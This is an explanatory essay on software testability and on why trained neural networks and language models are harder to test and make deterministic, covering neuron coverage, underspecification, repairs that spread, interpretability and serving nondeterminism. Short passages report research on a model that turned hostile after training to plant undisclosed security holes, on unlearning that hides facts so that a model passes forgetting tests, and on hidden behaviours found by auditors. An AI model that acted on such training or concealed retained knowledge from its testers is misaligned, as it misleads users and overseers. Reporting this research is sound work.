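# Making AI systems more deterministic and testable

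## What makes software testable

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what it does. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to software engineering, describes those inputs as a finite set that testers select from a usually infinite domain. A test is therefore useful mostly for what testers can infer from it about untried inputs. Some systems allow broad inferences from a few tests, while others can pass thousands without giving testers good reason to expect the next input to work. This difference is called testability, meaning how readily running a system on chosen inputs reveals any faults it has.

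Testability matters more now that language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, write software, answer customers and carry out long tasks on computers. Their behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. Engineers who deploy them face two difficulties that are easy to confuse. First, a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Second, good answers to a hundred questions may be weak evidence about the next one, even if every run repeats exactly. The concepts for distinguishing these difficulties come from older work on conventional programs, where the concepts are also easier to see.

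### Specifications, oracles and access

Take a shop's refund rule. A customer who returns an item up to 30 days after purchase gets the full price back, up to 60 days half of it, and after that nothing. As code:

```
if days <= 30:       refund = price
else if days <= 60:  refund = price / 2
else:                refund = 0
```

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to decide whether a given behaviour meets it. The refund rule is almost a specification, but it doesn't define how to round half of €9.99, so a refund of €4.99 is neither right nor wrong until someone settles the rounding. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) treats a specification as a function from each input to its set of acceptable outputs, so the shop could also decide to allow both €4.99 and €5.00.

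A test consists of running the program on one input and observing its behaviour. The test oracle is whatever decides whether that behaviour was right. A clerk with a calculator can serve as the oracle for refunds, but thousands of tests need an automatic one. An automatic oracle often checks only a necessary condition, such as that no refund exceeds the price, so it lets some wrong results through. Many tasks given to language models have no answer key, a difficulty that testers call the oracle problem. Bertolino and Strigini also distinguish three things that people commonly call bugs. A fault is the mistake in the program, an error is a wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is a wrong output.

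Software is also easier to test when it is controllable and observable. Controllability is how easily a tester can put a system into the state, and give it the input, that a test needs. Observability is how easily a tester can see what the system did, both internally and at its output. *A survey on software testability* (Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan, 2018) reviewed 208 papers and found that these were the factors most often linked to testability, with observability mentioned in 101 papers and controllability in 82. The definitions of testability it collected fall into two groups of similar size, one based on how little effort testing takes and the other on how likely testing is to expose faults.

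Freedman (1991), in *Testability of Software Components*, gave both words a stricter meaning: a component is observable if its output depends only on its declared inputs, and controllable if every output it declares can be produced by some input. Suppose the refund code looked up today's date instead of receiving the number of days. The same order would bring €100 this week and €50 next month, and a tester who did not know about the clock could not explain the difference. Freedman's remedy is to turn the hidden state into an explicit input, though the paper acknowledges that the component under test may then differ from the one in use. Hidden state can also come from other tasks running at the same time. A database operation that behaves regularly alone can return something else when another task updates the same record before it finishes.

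To test whether such design saves time, Freedman had eight students build and test a text-formatting program twice, first by translating an existing version that was hard to test and then by redesigning it. Four of them wrote specifications without hidden state for the redesign. On average, the redesign took these four 73% of the hours that the translation had taken, compared with 99% for the other four. This is weak evidence, because there were only eight students and they reported their own hours. One of the other four also matched the best ratio among those who wrote specifications without hidden state.

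Software is also easier to test when each component can be tested in isolation. A refund test that fails because the payment service is down doesn't show whether the refund code works. Testers avoid this problem by replacing the real service with a stub, a small stand-in that returns prepared answers. Harvey Mudd College teaches that when a component cannot run alone, everything it depends on should be tested first, so that a new problem is most likely in the new code.

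### Four tests for a refund rule

Suppose a tester runs the refund code for a €100 item at 30, 31, 60 and 61 days, and gets €100, €50, €50 and €0. If the code has three branches separated by two cut-off days, and each branch pays a fixed share of the price, these results determine the refund for every day. Such code can change its payout at most twice as the days increase. The tester has found both changes, one between days 30 and 31 and the other between days 60 and 61, so the payout must be constant everywhere else.

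Tests at the borders catch all the likely mistakes. If the first line has `<` instead of `<=`, the program pays €50 on day 30. If 60 is mistyped as 90, it pays €50 on day 61. Programmers misplace borders by one so often that the mistake has its own name, the "off-by-one" error, and *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search* (2019) gives this as a reason to test exactly at the borders.

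The general method is boundary value analysis. A tester divides the inputs into subdomains within which the program should behave uniformly, then picks inputs on either side of each border. Hierons, in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, distinguishes two kinds of fault that the method addresses. If a branch computes the wrong thing, almost any input from that branch will expose it. If a border is in the wrong place, only inputs between the intended border and the actual one will expose it, so the two tests should be close together to leave little room for an undetected shift. Even then, the tests can miss the fault through what Hierons calls coincidental correctness, where the program gives the right output for the wrong reason. For example, every branch returns €0 for a free item, so a tester who used one would miss a border that was wrong by a year.

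Finding the subdomains takes judgement. Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, point out that textbooks and standards describe the method abstractly and give no objective procedure for this step, though the rest of the method depends on it. The evidence that the method beats random testing is also mixed. By their account, an early study found random testing more effective, while later ones, including a trial on a real software project, found the opposite.

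In the refund example, the four correct payouts are evidence about untested days only if testers have reason to assume that the code has no unexpected special cases. A line left over from a forgotten promotion might pay nothing on day 47, and the four tests would still pass. Testers rule this out by reading the code or by knowing how people normally write such code.

### How a fault stays hidden

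In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller explain that a test exposes a fault only if the input causes the program to execute the faulty code, the execution corrupts the program's data, and the corruption reaches the output. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the test passes and the fault goes undetected.

For example, if the refund code has `<` in place of `<=`, and random tests draw the day evenly from 0 to 99 with a price above zero, every test executes the faulty comparison. The comparison gives the wrong result only on day 30, and that error always reaches the output. Each random test therefore has a 1% chance of failing, and a hundred of them miss the fault with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A single test on day 30 always finds it. Voas and Miller therefore define the testability of a program, for a given way of choosing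 inputs, as the probability that tests uncover a fault if one exists.

They estimate each step by experiment. To measure execution, they run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches a given line. To measure corruption, they alter the line slightly and compare the resulting data with the original. If 345 of 1,000 executions differ, the estimate is 0.345. For the last step, they overwrite a variable during a run and see how often the output changes. None of this needs an oracle, because the program is always compared with an altered copy of itself. Bertolino and Strigini doubt that the results carry over to large systems, where many failures come from subtle mismatches between modules that small artificial alterations do not resemble.

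A cruder indicator of testability doesn't require running the program. Voas and Miller compare the number of possible inputs with the number of possible outputs, and expect tests to miss faults where many inputs produce few outputs. Their example is taking the remainder after division by a small number. The refund rule is another example, since for any given price it reduces every possible delay to three amounts. Voas and Miller advise designers to confine such operations to a few simple modules and to expose more of the modules' internal data, contrary to the usual advice to hide it.

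### What passed tests allow one to infer

If a fault would probably have made a program fail its tests, and the program passed, it probably has no faults. Voas and Miller hoped to apply this reasoning to critical software by writing code in which any fault is likely to cause a failure, then testing it long enough to find any faults. Suppose that any fault would make a test fail with probability at least *h*. A faulty program then passes *T* independent tests with probability at most (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If this bound is 0.05, a classical statistician reports 95% confidence that the program has no faults.

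Bertolino and Strigini show how badly this can mislead. They imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are fault-free, and a series of tests that a faulty program passes 5% of the time. All 200 good programs pass. So do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that has passed is therefore fault-free with probability 200/690, or 0.29. The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. With *p* for the probability before testing that the program has no fault, and *t* for its testability,

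P(no fault | *T* tests passed) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *t*)<sup>*T*</sup>(1 − *p*)).

The prior *p* has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of the developers or an inspection of the code. Two programs, one by notorious incompetents and one by the best firm in the field, would earn the same "confidence" from the same tests, and nobody should trust them equally. (How low a failure rate a given number of passed tests can support is a related statistical question.)

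They also conclude that raising testability can do more harm than good. If testability means the probability that a program fails when faulty, then a highly testable program that still contains a fault will fail often in use. On average, this harm outweighs the benefit of raising testability until testability passes a threshold between 1/(*T* + 1) and 1/(*pT* + 1), where *T* is the number of passed tests and *p* is the prior. For 1,000 passed tests and a prior of 0.1, the threshold is between about 0.001 and 0.01.

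They resolve this by defining testability as the probability that the oracle rejects a test, given that the program is faulty. An oracle that inspects internal data can reject a test even when the output is right. Developers can therefore raise testability without making the program more fragile by adding assertions, which are statements in the code that raise an alarm when a condition fails. Having three independently written versions vote on each output goes further, because testers can see any disagreement without it harming the user.

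### When a finite set of tests is enough

The four refund tests gave certainty under an assumption about the code. *A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) examines when tests can give such certainty. It starts from the set of all behaviours the system might have, as far as the tester knows, and marks some as correct. A set of tests is complete if, for every correct behaviour and every incorrect one, at least one test is certain to distinguish them. The paper sorts testing problems into five nested classes. Most of its examples concern state machines, which move between internal states as inputs arrive.

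| Class | What a complete set of tests requires | Example that belongs to no smaller class |
|---|---|---|
| I | Finitely many tests | A deterministic machine with at most *n* states |
| II | Infinitely many, though finite sets come as close as one likes | A deterministic machine with no known limit on its states and one correct behaviour |
| III | An endless list of tests | A machine that may go wrong after one unknown sequence of inputs |
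| IV | More tests than any list can hold | A machine that may go wrong at one exact instant |
| V | No complete set need exist | A machine that should answer *b* but may sometimes answer *c* |

"Close" in Class II refers to the share of pairs, each of a correct and an incorrect behaviour, that the tests tell apart.

The refund code with three branches is in Class I. Without the assumption, and with the delay allowed to be any whole number, it is no longer in Class I, because for any program and any input, another program could differ on that input alone. A set of possible programs can still be in Class I when it is infinite. Rodríguez and colleagues consider all programs that compute either a strictly increasing or a strictly decreasing function of whole numbers, and call the increasing ones correct. There are infinitely many of each, but running a program on 3 and on 5 shows whether it is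 correct.

Ruling out possible faults can even make a problem harder by this measure. The Class III machine in the table is the Class II one with most of the possible wrong behaviours removed. Infinitely many near misses remain, and each can be caught only by its own test, so *n* tests exclude at most *n* of them. The grossly wrong machines were easy to catch, so including them had raised the score. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in how narrow the border is between correct and incorrect behaviour.

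A finite set of tests can still be very large. For a machine with at most *n* states, trying all input sequences up to length 2*n* + 1 is enough, but with ten states and two possible inputs, there are already about two million sequences of length 21. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) describes the standard example of this growth, a combination lock that opens only on one exact sequence. In practice, testers accept less than certainty. *Introducing complexity to formal testing* (Rosa Velardo, Rubio Díez and Rodríguez Laguna, 2020) develops a theory of how fast testing effort must grow as the required level of certainty rises.

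### Determinism, predictability and correctness

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if similar inputs give similar outputs, so the output for one input is a guide to the outputs for inputs like it. It is correct if it meets its specification. If the specification allows full refunds only for the first 30 days, code that always refunds the full price is deterministic and predictable, but incorrect from day 31 onwards.

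Dobslaw and colleagues divide the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs. This ratio was devised for finding borders, but it can also express predictability. For the refund code and a €100 item, the ratio is 0 between days 10 and 11 and 50 between days 30 and 31. The refund stays the same from one day to the next except at two known points.

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of bits. The same file always produces the same string, but changing one character of the file flips about half of the bits. Someone who had seen a million files with their hashes could not guess the hash of a new file. Programmers therefore cannot test an implementation from examples alone, but they can test it because the algorithm is public and gives them the correct hash for any input.

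Programs that use randomness can still be tested. Some sorting programs make random choices but still produce the same sorted list. A program that simulates a die varies its output by design, and a tester can roll it 6,000 times and check that each face comes up about 1,000 times, give or take a few dozen. Such programs usually generate their randomness with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so a tester can repeat the same rolls by setting the seed. This applies Freedman's remedy of making hidden state an input.

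The trouble comes from overlap between right and wrong behaviour. In the Class V example, a faulty machine can keep answering *b* however long it is tested. Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a correct machine and a faulty one that both answer at random but have no possible answers in common on one particular input. A single test on that input is enough to tell them apart.

### How a language model produces text

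A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Large language models have billions of weights or more, which start out random and are adjusted by training. A training program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves them all slightly. After a very large number of these steps, the network does well on the training examples and, if training goes well, on similar ones.

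A language model's training examples are mostly text, and its task is to predict what comes next. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of many thousands. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the token that followed. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on task attempts that people or programs have scored.

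To produce text, the software feeds in the tokens so far, and the network computes a score for each possible next token. These scores are the logits. A formula turns them into probabilities: with *z<sub>i</sub>* for the logit of token *i* and *T* now for the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses,

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

Suppose a model is about to state what a customer gets back after 31 days, and it has only three possible next tokens: "half" with a logit of 2, "full" with 1 and "nothing" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of "half" rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2. The software then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software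 takes the token with the highest logit instead, and sampling adds no randomness.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation to choose the next one, until it produces a token that marks the end. One different draw early on therefore changes the input to every later step. A refund chatbot works the same way: it receives the shop's rule and the customer's message as text and produces the refund amount token by token, without any line of code that compares the number of days with 30.

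## Why tests that work on code say less about a trained network

Suppose the shop stops asking customers for a number of days and lets them write in their own words, such as "Bought the kettle just after Easter, it has never worked, can I get my money back?" It trains a network on 20,000 old messages, each labelled with the refund a clerk gave, until the network can sort new messages into full refund, half refund and no refund. Even if the network always gives the same answer to the same message, the tester has far less information to work with than with the three lines of code.

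### A network in place of the rule

The labelled messages are now the specification. They define the right answer for only those 20,000 messages, and they include the clerks' mistakes. If the clerks were lenient every December, the network learns to be lenient in December. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes conventional code as built deductively and a learned system as built inductively, so a fault can come from the training data as well as from the software. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, adds that a bug may be in the learning program or the software framework beneath it.

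Developers usually test a network on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they kept out of training. If the refund network gets 97% of 2,000 held-out messages right, it will probably get about 97% of similar messages right. The score doesn't show which of those similar messages it will get wrong, or how it will handle messages unlike the ones in the data.

Four tests were enough to check the refund code for every possible day because its payout could change at most twice. The network has no such limit. One more word in a message can turn a full refund into half, and nobody wrote down where these changes occur. They can occur very close to a message that the network handles correctly. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language model used to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left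 its answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. A tester who had tried only the first misspelling would have had no reason to expect the second result.

### Coverage of code

Testers of conventional software can partly check what they have missed by measuring structural coverage, the share of a program's parts that the tests have run. In the simplest version, the parts are lines of code. Tests at 10, 45 and 70 days run every line of the refund code. If someone had left in a line for a forgotten promotion on day 47, a coverage report would show that no test had run it, so the tests would give no evidence about whether that line worked. Full coverage doesn't prove that the code is correct, because those three tests would all pass even if the first line had `<` instead of `<=`.

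Critical avionics software has to meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose the shop gives a refund if the item comes back within 30 days with a receipt, or if it arrived damaged. One test that ends in a refund and one that doesn't would exercise both outcomes. MC/DC also asks the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough:

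| Test | Within 30 days | Receipt | Damaged | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the deadline, 1 and 3 only in the receipt, and 3 and 4 only in the damage. Trying every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions, but MC/DC can be achieved with 11 in the larger case. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, calls for MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic. Engineers derive the tests from written requirements and then use coverage to find code that those tests never exercised. Such code means that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

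Code coverage works for ordinary software because a programmer wrote each branch for a reason. A network's program consists of loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function, and they run in full whatever the customer wrote. Whether the customer gets a full refund or nothing depends on the numbers passing through the loops. *DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017), which started research on coverage for networks, reports that a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code for most of the networks it tested.

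The closest equivalent in a network to a branch in code is a neuron, the unit in a layer that computes one of its weighted sums. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its sum is positive, so it is either on or off for a given input. But no requirement corresponds to a neuron being on, and there are too many on-off patterns to enumerate. A network with 478 such neurons, tiny by current standards, has up to 2<sup>478</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>144</sup>.

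### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* proposed to count neurons one at a time. With *N* for the set of neurons, *T* for the set of test inputs and *t* for a threshold that the tester chooses,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons in *N* whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (number of neurons in *N*).

The argument for measuring neuron coverage is an analogy with ordinary code. A program that fails only on one rare value will pass almost any random test, and a network may likewise fail only when an unusual pair of neurons is active. If a network mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, ordinary photographs won't reveal the error, because few of them show red noses. Ten random inputs ran all the code of every network in the study but never activated more than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

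Pei and colleagues also built a tool that searches for inputs to raise this number. It needs several networks trained for the same job, and uses them as each other's oracle: if all of them recognise a car in a picture and a slight change makes one of them see a face, at least one is probably wrong. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the input alone. The tool does the reverse, moving the input *x* step by step in the direction that increases

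Σ<sub>*k*≠*j*</sub> *F<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] − *λ*<sub>1</sub>*F<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*).

Here *F<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to the original answer *c*, *j* is the network that the tool is trying to make disagree with the others, *f<sub>n</sub>* is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and the two *λ*s set the relative weights of the terms. Further rules keep the input realistic, for example by allowing only changes in lighting.

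On 15 networks, the tool took about a second on a laptop to find each error. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The tests reached about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. This didn't establish that coverage helped find the errors, since the tool was searching for disagreement at the same time. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) made this objection early, arguing that the errors came from the adversarial search.

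In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether test suites with higher neuron coverage are better. They took two standard algorithms for fooling networks and added a term that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly over each layer's neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer cars. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of inputs that fooled the network in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 negative correlations) and sometimes skewed the networks' answers towards a few classes (21).

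Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but don't call neuron coverage useless; they warn against making it the goal of test generation. In the study, a "defect" is a successful attack that uses a small disturbance, so neuron coverage could fail to predict those defects and still help find other faults. Even so, the result removed the main reason for maximising neuron coverage.

By 2020, researchers had proposed finer criteria. Some divide each neuron's range into sections and count the sections reached. Others, inspired by MC/DC, track how features in one layer affect features in the next. NLC, a prominent criterion from 2023, drops thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two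 tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one. NLC's inventors dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The value ends at 62.5 if the ±5 pair comes first and at 100 if the ±10 pair does. In experiments, reordering lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

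In October 2026, Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors in language models, using old ones such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added 5,000 altered versions that it either got wrong or still got right. If coverage responds to errors, the versions the model got wrong should raise it much more. One criterion counts neurons pushed outside their usual range. In Llama-type models, it rose by 0.221 with the errors and by 0.216 with the harmless changes. Across all criteria, the errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless changes. Using coverage to guide the search for errors helped a little, by 4.56% or 3.35% (the paper gives both figures).

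The same study compared a varied set of tests with sets made by rewording a few originals, and coverage ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 cases. A tester can therefore use coverage to detect that a large test suite repeats the same few tests. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a model is reliable. At a low threshold, 5,000 ordinary inputs activated every neuron in BERT, but simple misspellings still made it fail. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers from eight years of this work and still lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

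### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks can get the same held-out score and still treat new cases differently, and no choice of coverage criterion would fix this. Suppose the shop trains the refund network twice, changing only the random starting weights, and both versions get 97%. One may have learned to work out dates, while the other may have learned that the word "broken" goes with a full refund, which was nearly always true in the old messages because people return broken things quickly. The two versions will give different answers when a customer writes about a kettle that broke after a year.

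D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier on the same data with the same program, changing only the random seed. On held-out images, the copies were almost equally accurate, with accuracy near 76% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in one known way. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was more than 2 points. They saw the same pattern when they tested networks that grade eye disease on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

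They call the cause underspecification. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and the random seed determines which one training reaches. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they can't distinguish between these settings either. Underspecification may also explain why comparing several networks works well for tools like DeepXplore, since independently trained networks should disagree most where the data did not determine the answer.

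Language models can differ even more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT in the same way, varying only the random seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on a stress test with cases like "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

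These copies shared one pretrained model, and varying that model as well costs much more. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam et al., 2021) released 25 versions of BERT, trained from scratch with different seeds, so that other researchers could distinguish general results from chance effects of a single training run. Repeating this for a large current model would cost too much for most purposes. Testers of such a model therefore see only one of the many networks its training data allowed, and have to choose stress tests without comparing those networks to find which behaviors the data left undetermined.

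### Repairs that spread

When a tester finds that the refund code pays €50 on day 30, a programmer changes `<` to `<=`. The mistake is in one line, and the fix affects only the inputs for which the two comparisons give different results. Bugs in large programs can be harder to trace, but programmers can usually find a line to change.

A wrong answer from a trained network can't be traced to a single faulty line of code, because every weight in a layer may have contributed a little. Zhang and colleagues describe low accuracy as a combined effect of the data, the learning program and the framework. They note that errors can grow or cancel as they move through the system, which makes their origin hard to find. They add that it is unclear how to divide a learned system into units that can be tested separately.

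The usual repair is more training, on examples of the right answer. How far its effects reach follows from the arithmetic. Write *f*(*x*, *w*) for one of the network's outputs on input *x* with weights *w*, and *L* for the loss on the example *a* that the developer wants to fix. One small training step of size *η* changes the output for some other input *b* by approximately

*f*(*b*, *w*′) − *f*(*b*, *w*) ≈ −*η* ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*f*(*b*, *w*) · ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*L*(*a*, *w*).

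The first gradient lists how sensitive the answer to *b* is to each weight, and the second lists how much the repair changes each weight. The answer to *b* stays the same only if the products of matching entries in the two lists add up to zero. When *a* and *b* rely on many of the same weights, there is no general reason for that sum to be zero. In code, by contrast, a program handles an input exactly as before if it neither runs the edited line nor uses that line's results for that input.

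In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found an example of such sharing in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. One neuron helps produce the word "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A developer who weakened that neuron to correct an answer about passwords could also affect an answer about the Bible. They also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

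Further training on a narrow task can have severe side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant put security holes into the code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A developer who tested only the coding behaviour would have missed this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that such training reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training, which is consistent with narrow training affecting behaviour on unrelated tasks.

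The same study tested methods of training models to forget facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of these methods seem to hide the facts but leave them in the weights. A model trained this way would pass an ordinary question-and-answer test of whether it had forgotten them.

Changing the prompt, the instructions that the shop puts before the customer's message, avoids retraining but has a similar problem. A language model computes each new token from all the text so far, so an added sentence about politeness can also affect the refund decision. Programmers can limit which parts of a program use a variable, but they have no reliable way to limit which decisions a sentence in the prompt affects. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists other changes that can alter a product's behavior while its own code stays the same, including a new model version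 from the supplier and updates to the documents that the system looks up. After any such change, earlier test results apply to the old combination of model, prompt and documents, so testers have to rerun the whole suite, including tests that seem unrelated to the change.

### Reading the numbers inside

Anyone who has a network's weights can record every intermediate value for any input, but those values are hard to check for errors. A programmer who inspects the refund code and sees that a variable called `days` is 31 knows it is wrong if the customer waited 13 days. Someone who inspects the network and sees that a neuron in layer 28 has the value 0.7 doesn't know what the value should be.

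Interpretability researchers try to work out what such values mean. For years, their results on single neurons were discouraging because many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained second networks to separate the concepts.

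In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the older view, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's positive and negative values count as two poles.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to neurons' jobs branching out during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" also came to respond to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

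Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap offer partial support. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. They think facts are spread over many neurons but remain readable, because the neurons involved mostly stand for related concepts.

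Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The two sides may be counting different things, since a researcher can know what nearly every neuron does and still not know what thousands of them will do together on a new input.

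The number of neurons that take part in a computation therefore matters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured this in 23 open models by switching off the weakest neurons at each token until the model's loss rose by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to a tester who wants to follow a computation from start to finish, so the larger model is harder to test this way.

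Partial understanding can still improve testing. Bertolino and Strigini's oracle could reject a test because of bad internal data even when the output was right, and readable neurons might make this possible for networks. In Shone and Dunlap's second study, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but now puts more effort into catching unwanted behaviour and tracing its causes.

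A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its neurons, but it is an incomplete record of how the model reached an answer. The newest models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Large conventional systems and aircraft

One could object that the comparison so far has been with a three-line program, and that networks differ from large software only in degree. Nobody can completely test an operating system or a bank's software either, and engineers who change one part of such a system often break another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that masked faults and errors that fade before reaching the output also trouble conventional software. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research in which code coverage also failed to correlate with finding defects.

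Much of the objection is right. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with an article on DeepXplore, concedes that most complex software is "approximately impossible to fully reason about", but adds that engineers have methods for reasoning about critical components and testing them extensively, and that almost nothing equivalent exists for networks. It dates from DeepXplore's early days, and researchers can now prove some properties of some networks, but the distinction still holds for large ones. A bank's programmers can put the code that moves money into a small module, specify it precisely and test every branch. If a shop's network spreads the decision to pay a refund over a billion weights, the shop cannot pull that decision out and test it separately.

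Standards bodies have faced the same gap. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, listed neuron coverage and several related measures among those available. The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing, and its second part applies general software testing standards to AI systems. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. Because MC/DC on a network's code would show very little, drafts of the standard extend the checks to the training data, the training process and the conditions in which the network is meant to operate.

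## Why the same prompt can give different answers

Suppose a customer sends the shop's chatbot the message about the broken kettle and gets a full refund, then a friend pastes in exactly the same message and gets a half refund. A tester trying to explain the difference has five possible sources to check.

The most familiar cause is deliberate sampling. Chatbots normally run at a temperature above 0, so the software draws each token at random. If "half" has a probability of 67%, as in the earlier example, about one reply in three will name a different refund. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes Claude sampling this way, with a cut-off that excludes the least likely tokens.

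Next comes arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

That order depends on the serving system, the software and hardware that run a model for many users at once. The serving system can also alter the prompt or the rule for picking tokens. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that Ollama, a program for running models, penalised repeated tokens by default and added a token before the prompt, even when the researchers had formatted the prompt themselves.

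The provider may also change the model, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud companies can do so without renaming it or telling anyone.

Finally, the tools and data the model relies on can change. The chatbot might look up an order that was in transit yesterday and has arrived today. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies a less visible case, in which software inserts the current date into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The refund code that looked up today's date had the same problem.

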